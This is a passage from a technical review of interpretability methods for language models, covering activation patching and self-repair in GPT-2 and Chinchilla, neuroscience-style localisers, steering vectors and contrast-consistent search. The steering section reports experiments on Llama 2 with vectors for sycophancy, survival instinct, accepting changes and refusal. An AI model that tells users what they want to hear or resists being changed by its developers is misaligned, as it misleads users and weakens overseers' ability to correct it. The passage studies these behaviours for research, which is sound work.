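Changing one pronoun alters the first two quantities only slightly. If the later network were linear, the third would be zero and there would be no interaction, however much the prompts differed.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small twice, once by noising and once by denoising. On a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.92 when the counterfactual swapped the names but only 0.51 when it used three new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three new names was 0.15.

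The drop in correlation in the larger model may exaggerate the disagreement between the two methods. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, and if most of them have almost no effect on the task, their order in either ranking means little. The methods could still agree better about the few heads that matter. In GPT-2 small, however, they disagree about several of the circuit's most important heads.

### The two effects in the indirect-object circuit

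Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for the circuit's 26 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three new names in each counterfactual. A positive number means the original activation favours the right name.

| Head | Class | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
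| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks twelfth by noising. Its output raises the score for "Mary" in a run where nothing else does, but in the original run other heads raise it too. Heads 8.6, 5.5 and 4.11 show the opposite pattern. They help the Name Movers find "Mary", so restoring them has no effect when the prompt doesn't contain her name.

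Keeping the 26 heads with the largest denoising effects would leave out eight of the circuit's nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads. Ranking heads by noising effect instead would keep all nine, but some of the Backup Name Movers would fall far down the list. Denoising effects also varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation larger than the mean for 22 of the 26 heads.

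Head 9.6 has the strangest figures. On average, restoring it to the counterfactual run raises the logit difference, and so does removing it from the original run. When both increases occur on the same pair of prompts, the interaction is a crossover, so no order-preserving change of scale could remove it. The increase after removal also suggests that the rest of the network more than compensates for the loss of the head.

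### Backup heads and self-repair

In self-repair, later components change their output to compensate for one that a researcher has removed. As a result, noising underestimates what the removed component normally contributes. Pure insertion fails in reverse here, because removing a component changes the others.

Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Movers by removing all three Name Movers at once and looking for heads whose direct effect on the logits was then above a threshold. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the removal and measured how much it changed each backup head's noising effect. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2, which normally lowers the logit difference, went from −0.36 to 0.24. But for three of the four backup heads that behave most like Name Movers, the effect changed by 0.02 or less.

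Those three may be weaker Name Movers that are always active. The studies don't necessarily contradict each other, since Wang and colleagues measured only direct effects and replaced activations with averages instead of activations from a single prompt.

The largest change came from Negative Name Mover 10.7, a head that Wang and colleagues did not class as a backup. Its noising effect was −1.25 in the intact model and 0.27 without the Name Movers. This change of about 1.5 is larger than the changes in all eight backup heads combined. A good part of the repair therefore seems to come from a head that stops lowering the right answer, not from heads that start raising it.

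*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They also intervened on larger components, replacing the output of a whole attention layer or feed-forward block with its output on other prompts.

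"The Hydra Effect" compared two measures of a layer's importance: the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and how far that logit fell when the layer's output was replaced. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers also lose any information they were getting from the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller.

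To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured how the direct contribution of every later layer changed after each replacement. When they replaced attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less after the replacement. In the middle layers, where these two effects were strongest, they together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Replacing the output of a layer that directly contributed 2 to the logit would then lower the logit by only about 0.6.

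When McGrath and colleagues replaced earlier layers, more of the repair came from attention, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from feed-forward blocks. At that layer, the size of the lost contribution predicted 92 per cent of the variation in the repair. Repair was incomplete, which Heimersheim and Nanda regard as helpful for patching because the remaining 30 per cent of a large effect is usually still visible.

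### Where self-repair might come from

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't come to rely on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary for it, although it may have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training occasionally damages components, which would also favour networks that can work without them, but they stress that this needs further research.

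Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe two mechanisms. In one, which they call anti-erasure, some neurons normally erase part of what earlier components write, but erase less when a researcher removes one of those components. This resembles what McGrath and colleagues saw in the late feed-forward blocks.

Their other mechanism is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the network computes the logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains has a larger effect on the logits.

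Suppose that before rescaling, one head contributes 3 to the logit difference and everything else contributes 9, and that the network divides by 3. The logit difference is 12 / 3 = 4, of which the head supplies 1. If removing the head also reduces the divisor to 2.7, the logit difference becomes 9 / 2.7 ≈ 3.3, so the removal lowers it by about 0.7 instead of 1. The smaller divisor offsets about a third of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

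A negative interaction in a transformer may therefore come from the rescaling step, even if no component acts as a backup for another. A shared blood supply similarly produced a negative interaction in the man born without an optic chiasm. Researchers can check for this effect in a transformer by holding the divisor at its original value and measuring how much of the interaction remains, but they can't hold the blood supply fixed in a brain scan.

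### Causes that single patches miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces some of these difficulties to the counterfactual theory of causation behind patching. In this theory, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Most patching experiments apply this test to components by changing one activation and seeing whether the output changes.

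The test fails when an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose two heaters are on and either could keep a room warm. The room would stay warm if only one were turned off, so the test, taken literally, implies that neither heater is warming the room. A researcher who noises one component at a time can likewise conclude that neither of two redundant heads contributes to the effect.

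Denoising solves the problem for the heaters, since turning on either one in a cold room warms it. It doesn't help with a backup that works only when something else has failed. Suppose the second heater has a thermostat and comes on only if the first one breaks. Noising the second heater has no effect, because it is already off. Head 11.2 is a partial example. Its noising and denoising effects in the intact model are almost identical, at −0.359 and −0.361, so its interaction with the prompt is close to zero. Those four runs give no evidence that the head would start to help if the Name Movers were missing.

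Mueller's second problem is that causal dependence isn't always transitive. A boulder rolling towards a hiker makes her duck, and ducking saves her life, but she would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. In a transformer, an early head might change what a later head writes, and the later head might change the answer, but the early head might have no net effect on the answer because it also acts through another route that cancels the first.

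This matters for any circuit that researchers assemble link by link, as Wang and colleagues did when they worked backwards from the logits. Each link can be real even if the whole chain doesn't affect the output. They guarded against this by testing the circuit as a whole, but their faithfulness score can't show that each chain within it affects the output.

### Patched states that no prompt produces

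Both Y01 and Y10 come from runs in which one component has an activation from one prompt while the rest of the network processes another. The model may never be in such a state on a real prompt, in which case the interaction might partly reflect how the network reacts to an unnatural mixture rather than how its parts normally work together.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested a wide range of intervention methods and found that they often produce activations outside the network's natural range. They point out that some patching experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15, which makes a large departure from that range likely. As a partial remedy, they propose a modified training objective for methods that learn where to intervene. Interventions trained this way worked better in unfamiliar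 conditions, though the tests used synthetic tasks.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes replacing an activation with one from a related prompt as a way to avoid the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda claim only that this tends to disturb the model less than setting activations to zero or to an average. The weaker claim seems right, because the patched activation is natural by itself but may not be natural in combination with the other activations in the run. For example, when the prompt names only Alice, Bob and Carol, a restored Name Mover still writes "Mary".

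Self-repair makes this worry more pressing. McGrath and colleagues remark that a model never loses a layer in ordinary use, so the ability to cope with such a loss looks like a waste of parameters. If components respond this way only after an intervention, studying their response teaches us little about how the model normally answers. But the same response could also occur in ordinary use. A feed-forward block that lowers confident predictions would do less on any prompt where the earlier layers are less confident, and researchers could look for this without patching anything.

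Even an unnatural patch can show that a component is able to change the answer. The size of the change is harder to trust, and so is the interaction, which depends on two patched runs.

### Patching several components at once

The direct way to find redundant components is to patch them together. The task of completing a later year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", provides an example. The researchers who first studied it described the early feed-forward blocks mostly as a chain, each relying on the ones before. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of blocks 1 and 2 with averages, separately and together, and measured how far the model's preference for later years fell:

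- block 1 alone: 0.374
- block 2 alone: 0.517
- both: 1.107

Removing both blocks together causes a loss 0.216 larger than the sum of their separate losses, 0.891. If the blocks worked in series, the joint loss would be smaller than the sum, because removing one would already make the other less useful. The blocks therefore seem partly redundant, which patching them one at a time couldn't have revealed.

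Vig and colleagues had made a similar comparison for the gender-bias tasks. The sum of the attention heads' separate indirect effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent, depending on the model and data, so the heads seemed to work largely independently. For individual neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0 while the joint effect was 112.3, so Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another.

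Much of that reinforcement could come from the scale. Vig and colleagues measured bias as a ratio of probabilities, and a component that adds to the logit difference multiplies this ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4 per cent, their separate effects would sum to 4, but together they would multiply it by 1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50, a joint effect of about 49. Neurons that are perfectly additive in logits could therefore produce nearly half the joint effect they found. The attention heads had much smaller effects on their task, and when effects are small, adding and multiplying give nearly the same result.

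Researchers can also patch whole groups of heads. On the indirect-object task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the circuit's 26 heads, the other 118, or all 144, using activations from three-name prompts. The logit difference changed by these amounts:

| | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit intact | 0 | −1.44 |
| Circuit removed | −4.75 | −3.68 |

The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is in place but lower it by about 1.1 when the circuit is removed, so removing every head does less damage than removing only the circuit. There is therefore no single answer to whether these heads help the model, just as there was no single duration for adding seven in the invented table for adding and translating.

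The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and a researcher has to run each combination on many prompts. Counting sets of every size, there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Even the circuit's 26 heads form 67 million sets. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model of biological cells, tested eight groups of three features, with seven combinations to remove in each group and 200 cells per group. An earlier study of pairs in the same project had found that removing two related features together always had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

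Wang and colleagues kept the number of combinations manageable by grouping heads that seemed to do the same job. This worked because they already had a good idea of what the heads did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the interactions to decide which groups to test. In the indirect-object circuit, heads of the same class mostly had interactions of the same sign, but the sign alone doesn't identify the class. Induction and Negative Name Mover heads both have positive interactions with the prompt, yet removing an S-Inhibition head makes an Induction head less helpful and a Negative Name Mover less harmful.

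They also warn against testing such methods only on transformers compiled from short programs. In 99 of 129 compiled models, every interaction was essentially zero, because each step reads only the variables it needs. A method that ignores interactions could therefore work well on these models and still fail on GPT-2.

Several other methods from 2025 and 2026 look for interactions directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one by Chen and colleagues (2025) that combines noising and denoising to recover redundant paths, and another by Aghilar and colleagues (2026) that measures how two components' dependence on each other changes as a researcher removes different parts of the network. Its own method removes a specified group of heads and then searches the remaining heads for backups. This takes at most one further patch for each remaining head, far fewer than testing every pair would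 take. The search can find only the backups for that group, so the researcher still has to decide which components to remove first.

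## Contrasting sets of prompts: language localisers and steering vectors

A large model has too many components to patch in every combination. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with voxels, and for language a standard way to narrow the search is a short preliminary experiment called a localiser. A person in an fMRI scanner reads sentences and strings of made-up words. The experimenter averages the brain's response to each kind of text, subtracts the average for made-up words from the average for sentences, and takes the voxels that respond more to sentences as that person's language areas.

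### The same sentences for a model and a brain

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the localiser on 18 language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words from the brain studies. In place of voxels they used units, the single numbers that make up the residual stream after each layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token has 131,072 units. For each unit they compared the size of its activation at the last token of the two kinds of text:

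t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances within each set. A high t means that the difference is large compared with the variation from one text to the next. The units with the highest t are the model's "language units".

In ten of the models, AlKhamissi and colleagues set these units to zero and gave the models two tests of grammar and one of general language understanding. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen units, averaging the results over three random draws. The table gives the average score on the three tests, in per cent, for four of the models.

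| Model | Units removed (1 per cent) | Intact | Without language units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 368 | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 768 | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,310 | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 | 75.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |

All ten models did much worse without their language units. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical member of a minimal pair, LLaMA-2-13B fell from 85 per cent to 51, about chance. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed instead. Removing very few units was enough to impair some models. Gemma-2B's average score fell by 24 points when it lost 46 units, an eighth of one per cent of its total, though LLaMA-3.1 lost less than 2 points at the same percentage.

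### What else separates sentences from non-words

The contrast is broad because a sentence has grammar, meaning, familiar words and a next word that the model can often predict. A unit that tracked the model's confidence would probably count as a language unit.

The sentences and lists of non-words also differ in length, a problem that doesn't arise in a scanner. Models break unfamiliar words into several tokens, so AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every text to at most 12 tokens. A sentence of common words would stay almost whole, but if each non-word takes three tokens, only four of the twelve non-words remain, and the last token may come from the middle of one.

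A second experiment separated some of these differences. It crossed real words with sentence structure in a factorial design:

| | Sentence structure | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | Ordinary sentences | Unconnected words |
| Non-words | "Jabberwocky" sentences | Unconnected non-words |

Human language areas respond most to ordinary sentences, less to either intermediate condition, and least to unconnected non-words. The models' language units showed a similar pattern on texts that weren't used to select them. They responded less when a sentence was scrambled, which suggests that they weren't responding only to familiar words. They also responded less to arithmetic, computer code and random characters, with the number of tokens matched. Predictability could still explain the four-condition pattern, because a sentence is easier to predict than the same words scrambled.

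In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object to the ablation. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing these outliers less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localiser selected such units, and that setting them to zero would have damaged the model whatever the task.

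The formula for t makes this less likely than it sounds. If all of a unit's activations are 20 times larger, the difference and the variation are both 20 times larger too, and t stays the same. An outlier gets into the language set only if it consistently distinguishes sentences from non-words. But the control can't rule outliers out, because its random units came from those left over after the selection, which excluded any outlier already in the language set.

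The results for Gemma-2B suggest that a few units matter a great deal. Removing a random 0.5 per cent of units lowered its average score by less than a point, but removing a random 1 per cent lowered it by more than nine points. If two of the three random draws at 1 per cent were harmless, the third must have lowered the score to about 41, close to the 38 it scored without the language units. A better control would use random units with activations as large as those of the language units, and would replace both sets with their average values instead of zero.

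The ablation also can't show that the units serve language alone. People with damage to their language areas can often still calculate and reason about other people's beliefs. But a model without its language units fails every task posed in words, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, because it can't process the question.

### Localisers for hard problems and other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two more localisers from neuroscience. One looks for units involved in demanding thought by subtracting a model's activations on easy arithmetic, such as 7 + 15, from those on hard arithmetic, such as 151 + 192. The other subtracts activations on stories about out-of-date photographs from those on stories about false beliefs, which activate the right temporo-parietal junction more strongly in people. Only three of ten models showed the expected pattern for arithmetic, and only four did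 for beliefs. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the arithmetic units lowered the score on a mathematics test from 48.8 to 39.8 per cent, but removing random units lowered it to 39.4 per cent.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) got worse results in a larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. They removed the top 1 per cent of units, the bottom 1 per cent, or a random 1 per cent, with 15 random draws per model. Removing the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than the controls on any of six tests. On one mathematics test, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones. On all three tests about beliefs, removing the arithmetic units did more damage than removing the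 belief units.

Subtraction itself may explain part of this. Hard and easy sums both require arithmetic, so subtracting one from the other removes units that help equally with both. If Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by the contrast, the lowest-ranked units respond more to easy sums, and a model almost certainly needs them in a mathematics test. The belief localiser also uses only ten stories of each kind, which is few for choosing among 100,000 units. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding a second contrast, between stories with and without pain or distress, and keeping the units that appear in both, which would be a conjunction design.

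These failures show that a contrast that works in the brain may not work in a model, even when the materials are the same. They aren't direct evidence against the language localiser, because Jamaa and colleagues didn't retest it.

### One language network or many circuits?

Hanna and colleagues used a different method to look for a language network. They chose five tasks that test the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five that use language for another purpose, such as recalling a country's capital or working out which of two years is later. The indirect-object task belongs to the second group. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they used counterfactual prompts to find the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance on each task.

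They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.11, about what two circuits of 100 connections would have if they shared 20 (20 / 180). Random circuits of a typical size would have an overlap of about 0.01. But the overlap between two circuits for form (0.15) was hardly higher than between a circuit for form and one for use (0.11), so the models did not seem to have one set of connections for grammar.

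Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one formal task recovered a median of 11 per cent of the performance on another, and a circuit for one task of use recovered 14 per cent on another. When the circuit and the task came from different groups, the medians were 1 and 5 per cent. The tasks therefore fall into two groups by how well their circuits work on other tasks, though 11 per cent is far less than a shared mechanism would recover.

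AlKhamissi's localiser and Hanna's circuits may give different results partly because they subtract different things. To study subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues compared "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". Both prompts are grammatical and the model has to work out the structure of each, so the circuit contains only what distinguishes plural from singular. Such circuits could overlap little even if the model uses shared grammatical processing, because each comparison would have removed it. AlKhamissi's localiser compares sentences with non-words, which differ in nearly everything, so its subtraction removes much less.

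*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, one grammatical rule at a time, and selects the top 1 per cent of units for each rule. Different kinds of agreement shared units, and the key results also held at 0.5 and 5 per cent. This seems to conflict with the low overlap among Hanna's formal tasks. But ungrammatical sentences are also surprising, so units that respond to any unexpected word would appear in the results for every rule.

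### Reading grammar from the activations

A researcher can also test whether activations contain enough information to tell two sets of sentences apart, rather than look for units that are more active for one set. Neuroscientists call this decoding. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe applying it to a language model treated as a "brain". They gave GPT-2 XL the 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs in BLiMP, recorded its activations at the last token, and trained a simple classifier for each of its 48 layers to identify the grammatical sentences.

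They ran the same test on GloVe, an older system that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging those numbers over a sentence discards word order, yet the classifier still scored above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, on 26 of the 67 sets. The paired sentences differ in vocabulary as well as grammar. If "at most" occurs mainly in the ungrammatical sentences, a classifier can separate "No boy knew fewer than six guys" from "No boy knew at most six guys" just by detecting that phrase.

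He and colleagues left out those 26 sets. On the other 41, the classifiers improved through roughly the first third of the network. They came within 1 per cent of their best score after about 14 layers for syntax, 16 for word forms, and 20 for rules that involve both syntax and meaning. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) later used the method to compare how models represent form and meaning.

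Page's objection to brain imaging applies fully here. A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, and He and colleagues' test includes no intervention that would show whether the model uses what the classifier detects.

### From a difference to a direction

Steering uses the subtraction to intervene on the model, rather than to identify which units differ. The researcher takes the whole list of differences, one for each number in the residual stream, and adds it to the model's activations on a new prompt. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), often cited under the name Rimsky, describes the standard method.

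They started from multiple-choice questions with two answers. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks for its consent. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. The researchers ran the model on the question followed by "A", then on the same question followed by "B", and recorded the residual stream at the letter in one layer. The difference vector is the average over *n* questions:

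v = (1/*n*) × Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)]

To steer the model, they added *v*, multiplied by a chosen number, at every token after the user's prompt. When they added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Llama 2 replied that eating only dessert was a great idea. When they subtracted the vector, it declined to recommend the diet.

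Panickssery and colleagues write that changing only the answer cancels "other confounding variables". The question does cancel, because it is identical in both prompts. The answer letter cancels only on average, and only if the answer showing the behaviour is labelled A as often as B. If it is labelled A in 60 per cent of the questions, the vector keeps 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the difference between the letters. Anything that always accompanies the behaviour remains in full, however many questions the researcher averages. For example, if accepting changes always means choosing an answer that begins with "Yes", the vector for accepting changes also contains whatever the model represents about saying yes.

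Adding the vector to a new prompt requires a version of pure insertion, because it assumes that the behaviour changes the activations there in the same way as it did on the original questions. It also assumes that the later layers respond to that change in the same way. Where the researcher adds the vector may also matter. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) adds it at every token position in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the vector can alter how the model processes the question as well as how it answers.

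### Steering under different instructions

Measuring a vector in one context and using it in another tests for interaction. Panickssery and colleagues did this with Llama 2 13B, although they presented the experiment as a comparison with ordinary prompting. They steered the model with no system prompt (general instructions that come before the conversation), with one that asked for the behaviour, and with one that asked for the opposite. The table shows the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, before and after adding the vector. The numbers in brackets are the changes expressed in logits, calculated from those averages.

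| Behaviour | No system prompt | Prompt for the behaviour | Prompt against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | 0.35 → 0.63 (1.15) | 0.52 → 0.78 (1.19) | 0.26 → 0.54 (1.21) |
| Accepting changes | 0.57 → 0.83 (1.30) | 0.79 → 0.93 (1.26) | 0.53 → 0.59 (0.24) |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 → 0.66 (0.70) | 0.81 → 0.94 (1.30) | 0.43 → 0.52 (0.36) |
| Refusing requests | 0.78 → 0.86 (0.55) | 0.95 → 0.92 (−0.50) | 0.74 → 0.83 (0.54) |

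For survival instinct, the vector has nearly the same effect under all three instructions, on either scale.

The vector for accepting changes came from questions without instructions. When a prompt asks for the behaviour, the vector's effect on its probability falls from 0.26 to 0.14, but the effect in logits is almost unchanged. The apparent interaction arises because probabilities have little room to rise above 0.79. A prompt against accepting changes, however, reduces the effect by more than three quarters on both scales.

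For immediate reward, the direction of the interaction depends on the scale: prompting for the behaviour makes the vector's effect smaller in probability but larger in logits. For refusal, adding the vector makes the model refuse more without instructions and less when the prompt already asks for refusal. No order-preserving change of scale could remove that interaction, but the fall with the refusal prompt, from 0.95 to 0.92, could be chance because there were only 50 test questions.

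Without any change of context, adding and subtracting the sycophancy vector both made the sycophantic answer less likely. With no system prompt, the probability of that answer was 0.63. Adding the vector lowered it to 0.60 and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, so the direction doesn't correspond to more or less sycophancy on these questions.

Panickssery and colleagues also tried a larger change of context, in which the model wrote free answers instead of choosing a letter. GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, and by this measure steering worked for all the behaviours, including sycophancy. This is good evidence that the vectors contain more than the difference between two letters. However, large multipliers made the writing worse, so the effect holds over a limited range of multipliers.

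Even if the effects added perfectly, the same vector could produce different behaviour in different contexts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the method ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. Suppose that 0 along the vector means compliance and 1 means refusal, and a harmless request puts the model at 0.1 and a harmful one at 0.9. Adding half of the vector moves these values to 0.6 and 1.4. A researcher could instead set the level to the same value on every prompt, which would make behaviour more uniform but remove the model's distinction between harmless and harmful requests.

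### Predicting when a vector will fail

Average effects can hide prompts on which steering does nothing or works backwards. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on individual inputs and found substantial limitations even on prompts like those used to produce the vector. For some concepts, much of the variation between inputs came from spurious biases. If a vector retained a preference for one answer letter, for example, it would help on questions where that letter matches the behaviour and hurt on the rest. Many vectors also worked on new kinds of prompt, but for several concepts they failed after reasonable changes to the wording. Vectors transferred better when the model behaved similarly on the original and new prompts, although this similarity only partly predicted success.

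One would expect this pattern if the interaction between vector and context were small for some behaviours and large for others. It also means researchers can't show that steering works in general by testing a few behaviours.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks in the activations for signs that a steering vector will be unreliable. It compares vectors from seven variations of the prompts and identifies two significant predictors of success. One is how clearly the activations with and without the behaviour form separate clusters. The other is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated.

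Directional agreement comes close to testing pure insertion on the original prompts. If the behaviour changed the activations identically in every pair, each difference would equal *v* and the agreement would be 1. If the differences had equal lengths and were orthogonal to one another, the agreement would be 1/√*n*, or 0.1 for 100 pairs. The formula would still return a vector, but it would not describe any single change that the model makes.

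High agreement among pairs does not show that the vector isolates the intended difference, because a side effect that occurs in every pair, such as an answer that always begins with "Yes", also raises agreement. Agreement among the original prompts also does not guarantee agreement with other kinds of prompts. A researcher could check this by computing a second vector from a different kind of prompt and comparing it with the first.

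A four-cell experiment can show whether two vectors keep their separate effects when a researcher adds both. We should expect some interaction even if the two behaviours are unrelated, because the network rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Suppose the stream and both vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Adding one vector gives the stream a length of √2, and rescaling the stream to length 1 shrinks the vector to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. With both added, rescaling shrinks each vector to 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. Adding the second vector therefore weakens the first by 18 per cent before any component has processed the second.

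### When the contrast finds something else

Researchers have also tried to find what a model knows by contrasting a statement with its negation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which uses pairs such as a question answered "Yes" and the same question answered "No". Nobody tells the method which answer is right. It looks for a direction in the activations that assigns each version a probability of being true, and it relies on the fact that exactly one of the two can be. With p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version, it minimises the average of

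(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The left-hand term is zero when the probabilities sum to 1. The right-hand term is zero when one of the probabilities is 0, which prevents the method from assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything.

Truth satisfies both conditions, but so do many other properties. Suppose some questions are about films and the rest are about books. A classifier could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" whenever the question is about a film, and do the reverse for books. For each question, its two probabilities would sum to 1 and one of them would be 0, so it would get a perfect score without distinguishing true answers from false ones.

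Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's conditions in this way. In their experiments, this method and similar ones produced classifiers that predicted some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. They conclude that such methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

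Difference vectors are less exposed to this problem, because the researcher labels which answer shows the behaviour. Both answers in a pair share the same question, so its topic, such as a film or a book, cancels out. The labels don't help with features that always accompany the intended one. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model simulating a character, where a direction might track the character's beliefs instead of the model's knowledge. Labelled examples can't separate the two if the character is right about all of them, so the researcher has to include statements that the character would get wrong.
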